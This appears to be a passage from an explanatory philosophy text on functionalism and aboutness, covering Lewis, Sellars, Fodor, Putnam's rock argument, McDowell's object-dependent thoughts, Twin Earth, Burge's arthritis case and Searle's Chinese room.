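*b* = the first member of the one pair (*x*, *y*) such that rain falling nearby causes *x*, and *x* and *y* together cause an umbrella to go up

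*d* = the second member of that pair

Each definition mentions the other state only as "*x*" or "*y*", so we can say what a thought is without first knowing what a desire is. This removes the circularity that Chisholm found, provided we can describe the inputs, the outputs and the connections between states without using mental words.

The toy theory is much too small to pick out a thought. Rain also causes a pattern of activity in Ann's retina that helps cause her to raise the umbrella, so the retinal pattern fits the description of *b* as well as her thought does. To exclude it, we have to add that *b* can also come from hearing a weather forecast, can last while Ann's eyes are shut, and tends to produce the thought that the streets will be wet. Lewis wanted to include all the commonplaces about mental states that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. He required only most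 of them to be true. If too few were true of anything, he held, there would be no such things as beliefs and desires.

His 1972 definition implies that "*b*" and "*d*" name nothing if two different pairs of states fit the theory equally well. By 1994 he thought it might be better to call such names ambiguous.

Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists have usually insisted on describing inputs and outputs in physical language. But if we describe raising an umbrella as a movement of a human hand, we exclude the Martian, and if we describe it as an attempt to stay dry, we presuppose a desire. Lewis later suggested describing a movement by what it would bring about in suitable circumstances. When a footballer passes the ball, her leg moves in a way that would send a ball to a team-mate if one were nearby on level ground. This description presupposes nothing about her beliefs,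 and it could also be true of an alien or a mindless machine. A flipper and a robot arm can therefore both produce the output in the toy theory.

### The role and what plays it

The definition describes the role of being caused by rain and helping to raise umbrellas. The state that plays this role in a particular system is the role's *realizer*. Ann, the Martian and the robot have different realizers for the same role. Ann's might be a pattern of activity in certain neurons, the Martian's a swelling of certain cavities, and the robot's a pattern of charge in a memory chip.

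Lewis used the definition to argue for identity theory. In Ann's case the argument goes:

1. Ann's thought that it is raining is the state that plays the rain-thought role in her.
2. Neural state N is the state that plays the rain-thought role in her.
3. So Ann's thought that it is raining is neural state N.

The first premise comes from what we mean by "thought", and the second has to come from brain science. Smart had argued that identifying experiences with brain states was simpler than believing in both. Lewis held that anyone who accepts the two premises must accept the identity, just as the people in the drawing room must conclude that X is Plum.

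In the Martian, a hydraulic state takes the place of N. Lewis therefore identifies a thought with a physical state only within a kind of creature, so the same thought is one state in humans and another in Martians. He agrees that Ann and the Martian still have something in common, because each has the property of being in whatever state plays the rain-thought role in its own kind. Many other functionalists identify the thought with this shared property. Lewis says they have the right property in mind but give it the wrong name.

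Lewis declines to call the shared property the thought because it doesn't cause anything. If someone fries meat in Footscray, the meat cooks because it was fried, not because it has the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. Likewise, Lewis argues, Ann's neural state makes her raise the umbrella, and the property of being in some state with that effect isn't a further cause. This seems right about what moves her arm. But a better explanation of why all three companions put up umbrellas would mention what they have in common, and in ordinary life we usually want that kind of explanation.

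Lewis had another reason for relating realizers to kinds, which was to solve a puzzle that Alward (2004) sets out in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*. A Martian can be in pain without being in the physical state that humans in pain are in, and a human "madman" can be in pain although his pain has abnormal causes and effects. In Lewis's example, pain makes the madman think about mathematics and snap his fingers. Lewis answered that the madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in most humans. Lewis (1983) applies the same idea to belief in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, explaining that we can't always work out what someone believes by studying him on his own, because what he believes can depend on the kind he belongs to.

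This is much less plausible for thoughts than for pains. If a man entered neural state N whenever he ate toast, and N only made him hum, it would be hard to believe that he thought it was raining just because N has something to do with rain in other people. Lewis himself allowed that as such cases get stranger, the states eventually no longer deserve their ordinary names. Making a man's mental state depend on other people also creates a problem. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) examines Lewis's criteria for choosing the right population. As the title suggests, if a man is in pain only because of how his state works in most of his population, we might be able to end his pain by killing the others.

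### Sellars on roles and rules

Sellars also separates what a thought does from what it is made of. In *Meaning as functional classification*, he distinguishes the role of an utterance from its "vehicle", the sounds or marks that play the role. He complains that philosophers who described thought as inner speech usually failed to make the same distinction for thoughts. The thought that it is raining is an •it is raining•, and its vehicle is a neurophysiological process in humans but could be a change in the Martian's cavities.

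Sellars was more critical of identity theory when it came to sensations. In *The identity approach to the mind-body problem*, Sellars (1965) discusses the version defended by his former colleague Herbert Feigl and explains why he is inclined to think it "either very exciting but false, or true but relatively uninteresting". The theory would be exciting if it meant that sensations are states of the sort that brain scientists already describe. But Sellars held that no physical vocabulary then in prospect could capture the qualities of sensations, such as the redness in a sensation of red. If we count as a brain state whatever some future science must include to explain those qualities, the theory may well be true, but only because it leaves so much open.

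So Sellars saw two problems where most philosophers saw one. deVries (2005), in *Intentionality and the mental*, describes them as the mind–body problem, about thoughts, and the sensorium–body problem, about sensations. On Sellars's view, the Martian could share Ann's thought that it is raining even if the rain looked and felt quite different to it. Lewis, by contrast, gave a functional account of both thoughts and sensations. Some people objected that he had left out what pain feels like. In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he replies that they are only talking about aspects of pain's functional role.

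Sellars and Lewis also meant different things by a role. Lewis's roles consist of typical causes and effects, while Sellars's involve rules about what ought to happen. Most of these are what he called *ought-to-be* rules, which are not instructions that a speaker follows. One such rule is that people ought to feel sorrow when someone close to them dies. Nobody can obey it by deciding to feel sorrow, but we can still judge whether a person's feelings are appropriate. Similarly, a child who says "This is red" when she sees a tomato usually isn't deciding to do anything. Her parents know how children ought to respond to tomatoes and have trained her to respond that way.

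The difference matters when people typically make mistakes. Suppose most people infer that it has rained whenever the street is wet, forgetting about street-cleaning. Their thoughts about wet streets typically cause this inference, so it belongs to the causal role of those thoughts. Sellars can say that the inference is a mistake and isn't part of the role that makes them thoughts about wet streets. Lewis can reply that our commonplaces about the mind already describe people as roughly rational, so they leave out some common blunders. But he then has to say which typical inferences are blunders, and he can't determine that from a description of typical causes and effects.

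According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars held that we acquire individual habits through natural causes, and that once enough of them fit together, it is right to describe us in terms of reasons and correctness. He did not think that rules add anything further to the brain. A Martian raised among other Martians could acquire its habits in much the same way.

### An inner sentence and its meaning

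Ann can believe, hope or doubt that it is raining. These are different attitudes with the same content, so the role that makes a state a *belief* differs from whatever makes it *about rain*. A belief typically comes from evidence and combines with desires to produce action, whether it is about rain, Venice or the number seven.

The toy theory blurs this distinction because it has a separate term for the rain thought. A full theory could not have a separate term for each of the countless things Ann might believe. In a 1972 footnote, Lewis suggested treating belief as one state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in degrees relates objects to numbers. A cup of tea at 60 degrees is related to the number 60, but the number doesn't heat the tea. We use numbers because their order matches the order of hotter and colder things. So a functionalist can accept that a report of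 Ann's belief relates her to a proposition, and still hold that a state of her brain, together with the role it plays, makes the report true.

We would still have to explain why one proposition is the right one for Ann's state. The American philosophers Hartry Field and Jerry Fodor proposed an answer in two parts, Field in his 1978 paper "Mental Representation" and Fodor in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and later work. On their view, Ann believes that it is raining if there is an inner sentence S such that:

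- Ann stands in the belief relation to S
- S means that it is raining

The belief relation is functional. Philosophers often say that S is in Ann's "belief box", meaning that S does what beliefs do, such as combining with desires to produce action. The box is not a place in her head. If the same sentence were in her "desire box", she would want it to rain.

The second condition needs a different kind of theory. Field looked for one that explains the truth of an inner sentence by what its parts refer to, and explains reference by causal connections with things in the world. Fodor later proposed that an inner word means rain if rain causes it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because rain does. A garden sprinkler outside the window may also make Ann think "rain", but only because she already responds to rain that way. Her response to rain doesn't depend on sprinklers. On this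 account, her word still means rain when the sprinkler causes it, so she can be wrong.

If we fill in the second condition like this, we combine the two analyses of aboutness. Ann's state is a belief because of its function, and it is about rain because its parts are related to rain. But we could instead follow Sellars and say that S is an •it is raining•, which would make both conditions functional. The two-part view is compatible with either a relational or a functional analysis of content, although Field and Fodor preferred a relational one. Vulcan is again difficult for the relational analysis, since no planet ever caused Le Verrier's inner word "Vulcan". Fodor had to appeal to what such a planet would have caused if it had existed.

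Our thoughts seem to have reusable parts, which is a good reason to believe in inner sentences. People who can think that Ann is taller than Tom can normally also think that Tom is taller than Ann. This is easy to explain if both thoughts are arrangements of the same inner words. The view also suits the robot, because a program can store sentences and reach conclusions by manipulating them.

Lewis was not convinced, because thoughts might be more like a map than a page of sentences. You can cut the sentence "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" out of a page of text. But you can't cut out a piece of a map that shows only that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, because any such piece also shows something about their size or shape. If Ann's mind works like a map, she may have one large system of belief, according to which it is raining and much else is true, with no separate inner item that is her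 belief that it is raining. Lewis thought that our ordinary beliefs about the mind leave open whether thoughts are like maps or sentences, so the meaning of "belief" can't require inner sentences.

In Lewis's own account, a system of beliefs and desires gets its content as a whole. The right content is, roughly, whatever makes the best sense of the behaviour the system tends to cause, given that people are fairly rational and don't have unintelligible basic desires, such as an ultimate desire for a saucer of mud. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker (2004) describes Lewis's view as a kind of "global descriptivism", on which the correct interpretation of someone's total theory is the one that comes closest to making it true. He argues that this is in tension with Lewis's rejection of a linguistic account of thought. The worry is understandable, since the idea of interpreting a theory is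 clearest when the theory consists of sentences.

If the Martian grew up where a different clear liquid fell from the clouds, we may hesitate to say that its thoughts at home were about rain, as with Putnam's Twin Earth. Lewis accepts that we may describe such thoughts by what they are connected to, which philosophers call *wide* content. But he insists that there is also *narrow* content, which doesn't depend on which liquid it is. Ann and the Martian could both believe that the liquid they have learnt to call "water" is falling from the clouds. The actual liquid matters more in Fodor's causal theory, so Ann and the Martian might share no thought about rain until the Martian had spent some time on Earth.

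### A rock that runs every program

In the 1960s, Putnam described minds as abstract machines. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving from one state to the next, sometimes depending on an input. On Putnam's view, Ann, the Martian and the robot could share a mental state by realizing the same automaton. In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that this requirement ruled out almost nothing, because nearly any physical object realizes every automaton that has no inputs.

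Take an automaton that simply alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock on the café terrace. Over four minutes, the rock warms up slightly and its surroundings act on it in changing ways, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Call its states in the four minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4. Now define two new states:

- The rock is in state A if it is in r1 or r3.
- The rock is in state B if it is in r2 or r4.

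The rock then goes through A, B, A and B, as the automaton requires. We could use the same method for a much longer sequence, such as the steps of a computer program.

A functionalist may answer that a rock doesn't produce the right outputs for its inputs, since it doesn't put up an umbrella when it rains. But Putnam argued that even if an object does produce the right outputs, we can use the same trick to find any internal states we like in between. Functionalists would then lose the advantage they had claimed over behaviourists, which was that they took account of what happens inside.

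David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that Putnam had considered only what the rock actually did. To realize an automaton, an object must also be one that *would* have gone through the right steps if things had been different. If a waiter had poured hot coffee over the rock in the second minute, it would have entered some state r9, which the definitions of A and B don't cover, and nothing ensures that it would have kept alternating between A and B. In a working computer, the next state depends reliably on the present one.

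Chalmers found that this requirement is still too weak. An object that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings can meet it for any automaton without inputs. An object that also has a memory of every input, and the right behaviour, can meet it for automata with inputs and outputs. He therefore required the states to have parts. The description of the system has to list many components, each component has to correspond to a separate physical part, and the state of each part has to depend on the others as described. We have no reason to think that the parts of a rock influence one another the way the components of a complex program do.

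This seems a good answer to Putnam, but the functionalist must then say how closely the parts of two systems have to match. A description that lists every neuron in Ann's head will probably exclude the Martian, while one that lists only a few large components may include very simple machines. The Ramsey–Lewis definition avoids the worst of this problem because it already requires several distinct states that are causally connected to one another. The rock's state A, which is just r1 or r3, seems to be an arbitrary combination, like being fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. Many different arrangements of electrons can also store the same digit in a computer's memory, but they would all have the same effect on the rest of the machine.

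### Which views allow a computer to think

The views give different verdicts on Ann's companions:

| View | The Martian | The robot's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Type identity, with human brain states | Cannot think that it is raining | Cannot think that it is raining |
| Lewis and Armstrong | Can, if a hydraulic state plays the role in its kind | Can, if an electronic state plays the role in its kind |
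| Putnam's view of the 1960s, with Chalmers's conditions | Can, if its parts have the right organisation | Can, if its parts have the right organisation |
| Sellars | Can, if its states fall under rules of correctness as ours do | Can, on the same condition |
| Field and Fodor | Can, if it has an inner sentence that means that it is raining | Can, but the sentence must not get its meaning only from the programmers |

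None of the four views that allow a computer to think implies that the robot at the café door does. Putting up an umbrella and saying that it is raining are good evidence of a thought, but a machine could also do both by looking up each response in an enormous list, as Block's lookup machine does. Fewer machines will fit the description of the role if it comes from detailed research on human psychology rather than from what everybody knows, which matters for the software agent.

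Computers pose a special difficulty for Lewis's view. For him, which state realizes a role depends on the creature's kind, and one of his criteria for choosing a population was that it should be a natural kind, such as a species. It isn't clear what kind a computer belongs to. Chips of different designs can run the same program, and one chip can control a robot in the morning and calculate a payroll in the afternoon. If a state of the chip plays the rain-thought role only while the robot's program is running, the relevant kind is presumably machines running that program. But we would be choosing that kind for how its members function rather than what they are made of.

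## Thinking of a red cube in plain view

Ann walks into a gallery and sees a red wooden cube standing in an alcove. She thinks, "That cube is red." In the next room Tom looks into another alcove and has what seems to him to be the same thought. His alcove is empty, but an artist has painted a cube on the back wall so skilfully that it looks solid. From where Ann and Tom are standing, the two scenes look exactly alike.

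The relational analysis suits a thought about something in plain view much better than it suits Le Verrier's thoughts about Vulcan, a planet that didn't exist. Here the object exists, and the thinker is looking at it. The philosopher John McDowell uses such thoughts in "Intentionality as a Relation", the last of three lectures he published in 1998. He admires Sellars and agrees with him that seeing involves concepts. But he argues that Sellars, by refusing to treat aboutness as a relation, made it impossible to understand how we can think about a thing we simply see.

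### A thought that needs its cube

We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. Ann's thought is true if and only if the particular cube she is looking at is red.
2. So what she thinks depends on which cube it is. If the gallery had put out a different cube that looked the same, the colour of that other cube would have mattered instead.
3. In Tom's case, there is no cube whose colour could make "That cube is red" true or false.
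4. So Ann's thought has a content that Tom's lacks, and she could not have had that thought if there had been no cube.

Philosophers call such thoughts *object-dependent*.

The first step would fail if Ann thought of the cube only by description, as the red cube in front of her. Tom could then have a thought of exactly the same kind, and his would be false because there is no cube in front of him. But suppose that Ann, without realising it, is looking into an angled mirror. The cube she sees is off to her left, and another red cube stands directly in front of her, hidden by the mirror. The description fits the hidden cube, but she is thinking about the one she sees, so her thought would still be true if somebody painted the hidden cube green.

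Searle proposed a cleverer description, roughly "the cube that is causing this experience", which fits the right cube even with the mirror. One objection is that a small child can surely think about a cube without thinking about her own experiences. Searle answers that the experience itself sets this condition, whether or not the child could put it into words. So the first step is plausible but open to dispute.

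The conclusion about Tom is harder to accept. He is thinking something, since he reaches out as if to touch a cube and is surprised when his fingers meet plaster. McDowell can say that Tom falsely believes there is a red cube in the alcove. Tom can have this belief without there being a cube, and it explains why he reaches. On this account, he lacks a further thought about a particular cube, although it seems to him that he has one.

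A critic will reply that Ann also believes there is a red cube in her alcove. If that belief is enough to explain why Tom reaches out, it is enough to explain why Ann does, and her object-dependent thought seems unnecessary to the explanation. But that thought helps to explain other actions. Suppose an attendant puts an identical cube next to the first and then carries the first away. Ann may follow the attendant because she was thinking about *that* cube, and the belief that there is a red cube in the alcove would not lead her to do this.

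### Words on both sides

Sellars's analysis of meaning seems to have no place for Ann's cube. Saying that German "rot"s are •red•s only uses one word to classify others. He held that all statements about meaning connect items within what he called the conceptual order, the order of words and thoughts, and not with anything in the real order, which includes cubes and cities. McDowell objects that this leaves the cube out of the account of what Ann is thinking. We can classify her thought as a •that cube is red•, but we could apparently classify Tom's the same way.

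McDowell thinks Sellars overlooked an alternative. In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for certain formal languages, and Davidson later adapted his method to describe languages like German. Such a description would include statements like these:

"Venedig" refers to Venice.

"Rot" is true of a thing if and only if the thing is red.

Each statement has a German word on the left and, on the right, our own words used in the ordinary way to talk about a city or about red things. McDowell concludes that we can state relations between words and things from within our own language, without stepping outside all language to compare it with the world, which both he and Sellars consider impossible.

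This is a good point about the word "refers". Like other statements of relations, "'Venedig' refers to Venice" implies that Venice exists, and it stays true if we replace "Venice" with "the Queen of the Adriatic". Sellars designed his own formula for reference to allow the same replacement, so he has no grammatical reason to avoid McDowell's reading.

But these statements don't explain much. Davidson conceded in 1977 that a list of names and their bearers does not explain what reference is. Someone who wondered what makes "Venedig" refer to Venice would learn nothing from being told that it does. McDowell accepts this because he doubts that philosophers need to explain reference in other terms. Sellars wanted an explanation and looked for it in the rules for using words and in a natural relation between words and things.

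### Rules that mention cubes

"Rot"s are •red•s only if they have the right entry transitions. The rule is roughly that people who are asked the colour of a red thing in good light ought to say "This is red". This rule is about red things rather than the words "red things". If German speakers drew all the right inferences with "rot" but said it only when they saw grass, "rot"s would not be •red•s. So even though a meaning statement sorts words with words, it is true only if the speakers of the language respond properly to things that are not words.

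That answers part of McDowell's charge. The philosopher Johannes Haag, who compares McDowell with Kant and Sellars, similarly finds that Sellars's answers differ considerably from McDowell's, but not always where McDowell thinks they do.

The rules for "red" and "cube" apply equally to every red cube, but Ann is thinking about one in particular, so we also need an account of "that". In one sense Ann and Tom use "that cube" with the same function, since they have learnt the same rule of English. But Ann's use of the phrase tracks a particular cube. Her eyes follow the cube if it moves, and if she walks round it and adds "It's chipped at the back", she is still talking about the same cube. Tom's use begins in the same way but fails as soon as he steps to one side and the painted cube looks flat.

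Dot quotes can capture either sense. Suppose a friend points at Ann's cube and says, "Ann thinks that that cube is red." He offers his words "that cube" as a sample, and his use of them is tied to the cube he is pointing at. If we require a thought to match the sample in this respect too, none of Tom's thoughts will qualify. Sellars lets us decide how closely two functions have to match, so he can allow a classification that only object-dependent thoughts satisfy. This gives McDowell much of what he asked for. But it makes the cube part of the circumstances in which Ann's thought functions, whereas McDowell wants the cube itself to be what she has in mind.

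### A picture of three things

Sellars called his natural relation between words and things *picturing*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he adapted the idea from Wittgenstein's early work so that picturing relates objects to objects, not facts to facts. It relates things in the world to sentences considered simply as marks, sounds or events, without regard to what they mean.

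Suppose three things stand in a row on a table. From left to right they are a red cube called A, a green ball called B and a red cone called C. An observer writes five sentences on a sheet of paper:

- A is red.
- C is red.
- A is left of B.
- B is left of C.
- A is left of C.

If we ignore the fact that we can read them, these are marks with certain shapes, arranged in certain ways. We can pair them with what is on the table:

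| On the table | On the paper |
|---|---|
| The cube | The mark "A" |
| The ball | The mark "B" |
| The cone | The mark "C" |
| A thing's being red | A mark's having "is red" after it |
| One thing's being to the left of another | Two marks' having "is left of" between them |

The words "is red" are not paired with a further object called redness. They serve to give the mark "A" a feature that it would otherwise lack, much as bold type does in Jumblese. Let *n*(*x*) be the mark we have paired with a thing *x*. The sentences picture the table correctly if these two conditions hold for any different things *x* and *y* on it:

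*x* is red ⇔ somewhere on the paper, "is red" comes after *n*(*x*)

*x* is left of *y* ⇔ somewhere on the paper, "is left of" comes between *n*(*x*) and *n*(*y*), in that order

The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if", so missing sentences count too. There is no sentence "B is red", just as a good map shows no lake where there is none. We have nine cases to check, namely whether each of the three things is red and whether each of the six ordered pairs stands in the relation. All nine are correct. If someone paints the cone blue and nobody changes the paper, eight are still correct. So a picture can be more or less accurate. It can also be more or less detailed, and adding words for shades of red would make this one more detailed. Sellars thought one task of science was to improve our pictures in both ways.

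Sellars was interested in pictures that a system produces and keeps up to date by interacting with its surroundings, rather than in matches that arise by luck, as a sheet of paper might match a table. In his 1960 paper "Being and Being Known", he imagined a robot that sends out radiation, detects what bounces back and prints sentences on a tape about what is where and when. It can also go over the tape and add to it, for example by printing a sentence about thunder after one about lightning. As the robot moves around, the tape becomes a fuller picture of its environment. An engineer could describe all of this without saying that anything on the tape has a meaning.

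### Why picturing is not meaning

A match between the paper and the table is not enough to determine what the marks refer to. If we pair "A" with the cone and "C" with the cube, leave "B" with the ball, and pair "is left of" with being to the *right* of something, all nine cases still match. To know whether "A" names the cube or the cone, we have to look at how the observer uses the marks. She wrote "A is red" after looking at the cube, and she would pick up the cube if someone asked her for A.

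When the child paints the cone blue, "C is red" no longer pictures the cone correctly. The sentence is now false because it still means what it did before. A tree's rings match a series of wet and dry summers but don't mean anything in the way a sentence does. A narrow ring can mislead a botanist without the tree having made a mistake about the weather. Much of what we say also has a meaning without picturing anything. In Sellars's view, only simple statements of fact are pictures, so "and", "ought" and "if" don't need counterparts on the table.

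Sellars also used picturing to defend his account of truth. He held that a true statement is one that is correctly assertible under the rules of the language, given whatever further information those rules call for. A critic might ask why a statement that is correct by our rules should tell us anything about the world. Sellars replied that a language can be about the empirical world only if the simplest statements its speakers make in observing and acting form a map of their surroundings. The rules of such a language produce a map because people teach one another to respond to things in regular ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds echoes of this idea in Ruth Millikan's biological theory of meaning and in Huw Price's distinction between two kinds of representation, one of which involves keeping track of the environment.

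### Water in 1750

Sellars's reply to McDowell works only if a thought's role can extend beyond the thinker's body. Putnam's Twin Earth story tests this. The liquid in Twin Earth's rivers is XYZ rather than H₂O, and the year is 1750, when chemists on neither planet could have told the two apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth who has had the same kinds of experience. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ. If a spaceship took Oscar to Twin Earth and he called a glass of XYZ "water", he would be wrong, even though nobody could yet show it.

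In 1986 Block distinguished two ways of describing a functional role. A *short-armed* role begins with the stimulation of the senses and ends with movements of the body. A *long-armed* role, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman preferred, also includes the things that stimulate the senses and the things the body acts on. Oscar and his double have thoughts with the same short-armed roles, so any difference in what they think must come from the long-armed ones.

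Sellars's functional roles extend beyond the head, because entry transitions start from things in the world. But we still have to say which features of those things matter. If the rule is to call any clear, drinkable liquid in a river "water", Oscar and his Twin Earth double follow the same rule and mean the same by the word. People in 1750 could not have taught a rule that mentions H₂O, because they did not know water's composition.

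A more promising rule uses samples. People point to the liquid in their own rivers and apply "water" only to the same kind of stuff. If they stopped calling a look-alike "water" on learning that it had a different composition, that would be evidence that they follow this rule. Under the rule, what they may call "water" depends on what is in the rivers, whether or not they know its composition. This is close to Putnam's view of such words, and it lets Sellars agree that Oscar and his double use "water" differently.

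Sellars could still let the purpose of a translation determine whether the Twin Earth word is a •water•. A thirsty traveller can translate it as "water" with no ill effects, but a chemist can't. We can choose how to classify the two uses but not which liquid people on each planet learnt to call "water", so the word's reference doesn't have to depend on the translator's purposes, as Putnam might complain it would.

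### Arthritis in the thigh

In 1979 the American philosopher Tyler Burge described a case that does not need a second planet. A man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that he has it in his wrists and fingers. He tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so the man can't have it in his thigh. He accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

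Burge then imagines that the man's body and experiences had been the same up to this visit, but that everyone around him used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His fear would then have been correct. Burge argues that the man would have beliefs about this wider class of ailments and none about arthritis, because neither he nor anyone he learnt from would have a word for arthritis. So what he thinks depends partly on how other people use their words.

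Sellars can accept this more easily than many functionalists, because he thinks a word's role depends on rules that people learn from others. The man's readiness to accept the doctor's correction is a good reason to apply those rules to him, and by those rules he has made a mistake about arthritis rather than given the word a new meaning. Someone who insists on short-armed roles has to say that the man's thoughts are the same in both communities. Lewis's narrow content is one way to defend that claim, but our ordinary reports of the man's thoughts would still differ.

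Burge's case doesn't support the relational analysis, though. The man's thigh and joints are the same in both communities, and the difference is in how doctors and other speakers use a word. His thought is not about those speakers. So a thought's content can depend on a relation to one thing while the thought is about another, and showing that content depends on the environment isn't enough to establish the relational analysis.

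With the cube and the water, the relation is at least to the object of the thought. But a long-armed role includes many relations. Light from the cube reaches Ann's eyes, she turns her head to follow the cube, and she can put her hand on it. The lamp above the cube also helps to cause her thought, yet she isn't thinking about the lamp. Her thought is about the cube because of what it leads her to do and say. She reaches for the cube, and she takes back "That cube is red" if she learns that a white cube is standing under a red lamp. Long-armed roles therefore give the relational theorist an object at the other end. But they do so by making function decide which of Ann's many relations matter. (Whether a program trained only on text has any relations of this kind belongs to its own case.)

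### Sunburn and the reddest cube

Two patches of burnt skin can look the same under a microscope even if the sun caused one and a lamp caused the other, but only the first is sunburn. Davidson used this example in 1987 to show that a state can be inside someone even though we classify it by something outside them. A doctor who calls a patch of skin sunburnt is classifying it, but she is right only if the skin has a certain causal relation to the sun.

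This suggests a compromise between Sellars and the relational theorists. As Sellars held, we classify a thought when we report it, but the report may be true only because the thinker is related to the world in certain ways. The compromise works well for "Ann thinks that Venice is sinking". We say what kind of thought she has, and her thought belongs to that kind partly because people's use of "Venice" is connected with the city.

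It works less well for a report such as "There is a cube that Ann believes to be red." Like the first of Chisholm's four statements about John, this report implies that the cube exists. It also lets us replace one description of the cube with another. If the cube is the last thing the artist made, then the last thing the artist made is something Ann believes to be red, even if she has never heard of the artist. In both respects, the report is like "There is a cube that Ann is standing next to."

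To adapt Sellars's formula for reference to Ann's thought, we have to mention a link between Ann and the cube. Without that link, the formula would say that, for some S, Ann has a thought that joins S to a •red•, and S is materially equivalent to our •that cube•. Suppose Tom, who has never been in Ann's room, reflects that the reddest cube in the gallery must be red. If Ann's cube happens to be the reddest, this formula implies that there is a cube Tom believes to be red in the same sense as Ann does, even though he has no idea which cube it is. David Kaplan raised this kind of problem in 1968 with the thought that the shortest spy is a spy, which you can be sure is true without suspecting anyone in particular. He concluded that the way someone thinks of a thing must have come from that thing in the right way.

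A narrower compromise is therefore better. The words after "that" classify a thought. When we also single out an object and say that the thought is about *it*, we may be adding that the thinker is suitably related to that object. We can add this for Neptune but not for Vulcan, which does not exist. The compromise keeps Sellars's account of what the that-clause does but gives up his most general claim, that no attribution of aboutness states a relation.

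### What McDowell would still reject

The comparison with sunburn assumes that the skin is the same in both cases and only its history differs. If thoughts are like this, Ann and Tom share a state of mind, and the difference is that Ann also has a cube in front of her. McDowell rejects this. He holds that Ann's experience makes the cube itself present to her, while Tom's only seems to do so. Their experiences have no common core to which we can add a cube. They are similar in that Tom can't tell that no cube is present to him.

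McDowell would also reject picturing as an account of how the world constrains our thoughts. Valencia (2025), in *Reason, Nature, and the Image of Man-in-the-World*, explains that both Sellars and McDowell want something outside our thinking to constrain it. For Sellars, perception combines a conceptual response with nonconceptual sensations, and picturing connects the conceptual response causally with the world. McDowell holds that experience is entirely conceptual and is already direct contact with things, so we need no further link. If someone asks Ann why she thinks the cube is red, she can answer that she sees it, and she would not mention a correspondence between events in her brain and objects in the gallery.

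Sellars could reply that he never offered picturing as Ann's *reason*. An optician who explains how light forms an image in Ann's eye isn't stating her reasons either, but the explanation may still be needed. McDowell thinks philosophy doesn't need an explanation of this kind. He argues that people acquire a *second nature* when they grow up with a language and a culture, and that this includes the ability to see how things are and to treat what they see as a reason. He considers this ability natural, even though natural science doesn't describe it in those terms. Valencia finds this criticism of Sellars compelling, but describes the dispute as a stalemate over whether philosophers should try to fit reasons into a scientific account of the world or resist the demand to do so.

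McDowell's position is most attractive for people like Ann, since nobody seriously doubts that she can see a cube and think about it. It is less helpful for deciding whether Sellars's robot sees the cube or only prints sentences that match it. McDowell can say that the robot sees the cube if it has the right sort of second nature, but we would then need a way to tell whether it does. Sellars would examine what causes the robot's sentences, what it infers from them, what it does as a result, and whether anyone can correct it.

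## Searle's Chinese room and Block's lookup machine

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with general information about restaurants could answer that he didn't. Supporters of what the philosopher John Searle called *strong AI* claimed that such a program understands the story and helps explain how people understand stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that both claims are unfounded, however good the program is.

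### A man with a rule book

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked alone in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, with rules in English for matching characters across the batches by shape and for choosing which characters to pass back. Without his knowing, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and the rules a program. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and to people outside, his answers in both languages look equally good.

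We can set out the argument like this:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

The details of the program don't matter, because a man could in principle follow any program by hand. Searle allowed that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood English better than French and French better than German. But he said he understood no Chinese at all, and he thought a computer understands nothing. To the man in the room, the characters for "hamburger" are not about hamburgers or anything else.

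Searle later gave a shorter version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms". He argued that programs have only syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form), while minds have semantics (their states are about things). Syntax isn't enough for semantics, so programs aren't enough for minds. David Chalmers parodied this argument in 1996. A recipe is only a string of words, and no string of words is enough to make anything crumbly, yet following a recipe may produce a crumbly cake. A running program is likewise a physical process and may have features that its text lacks. Searle held that a program's formal steps have no causal power of their own except to bring about the next step. The two sides disagree about whether that power is enough for a mind, so the shorter version still needs the story of the room to support it.

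### The system and the robot

The best-known answer to Searle, the *systems reply*, is that the second premise is false. On this view, the man is only part of the system that runs the program. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle thought it absurd that adding bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce something that does. His cleverer answer was to suppose that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head, even outdoors. Everything in the system is then in him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

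That last step is doubtful. A laptop can run a program that imitates a 1980s home computer. The imitated computer can crash while the laptop keeps working, even though everything in the imitated computer is also in the laptop. So something could be true of a system inside the man without being true of the man.

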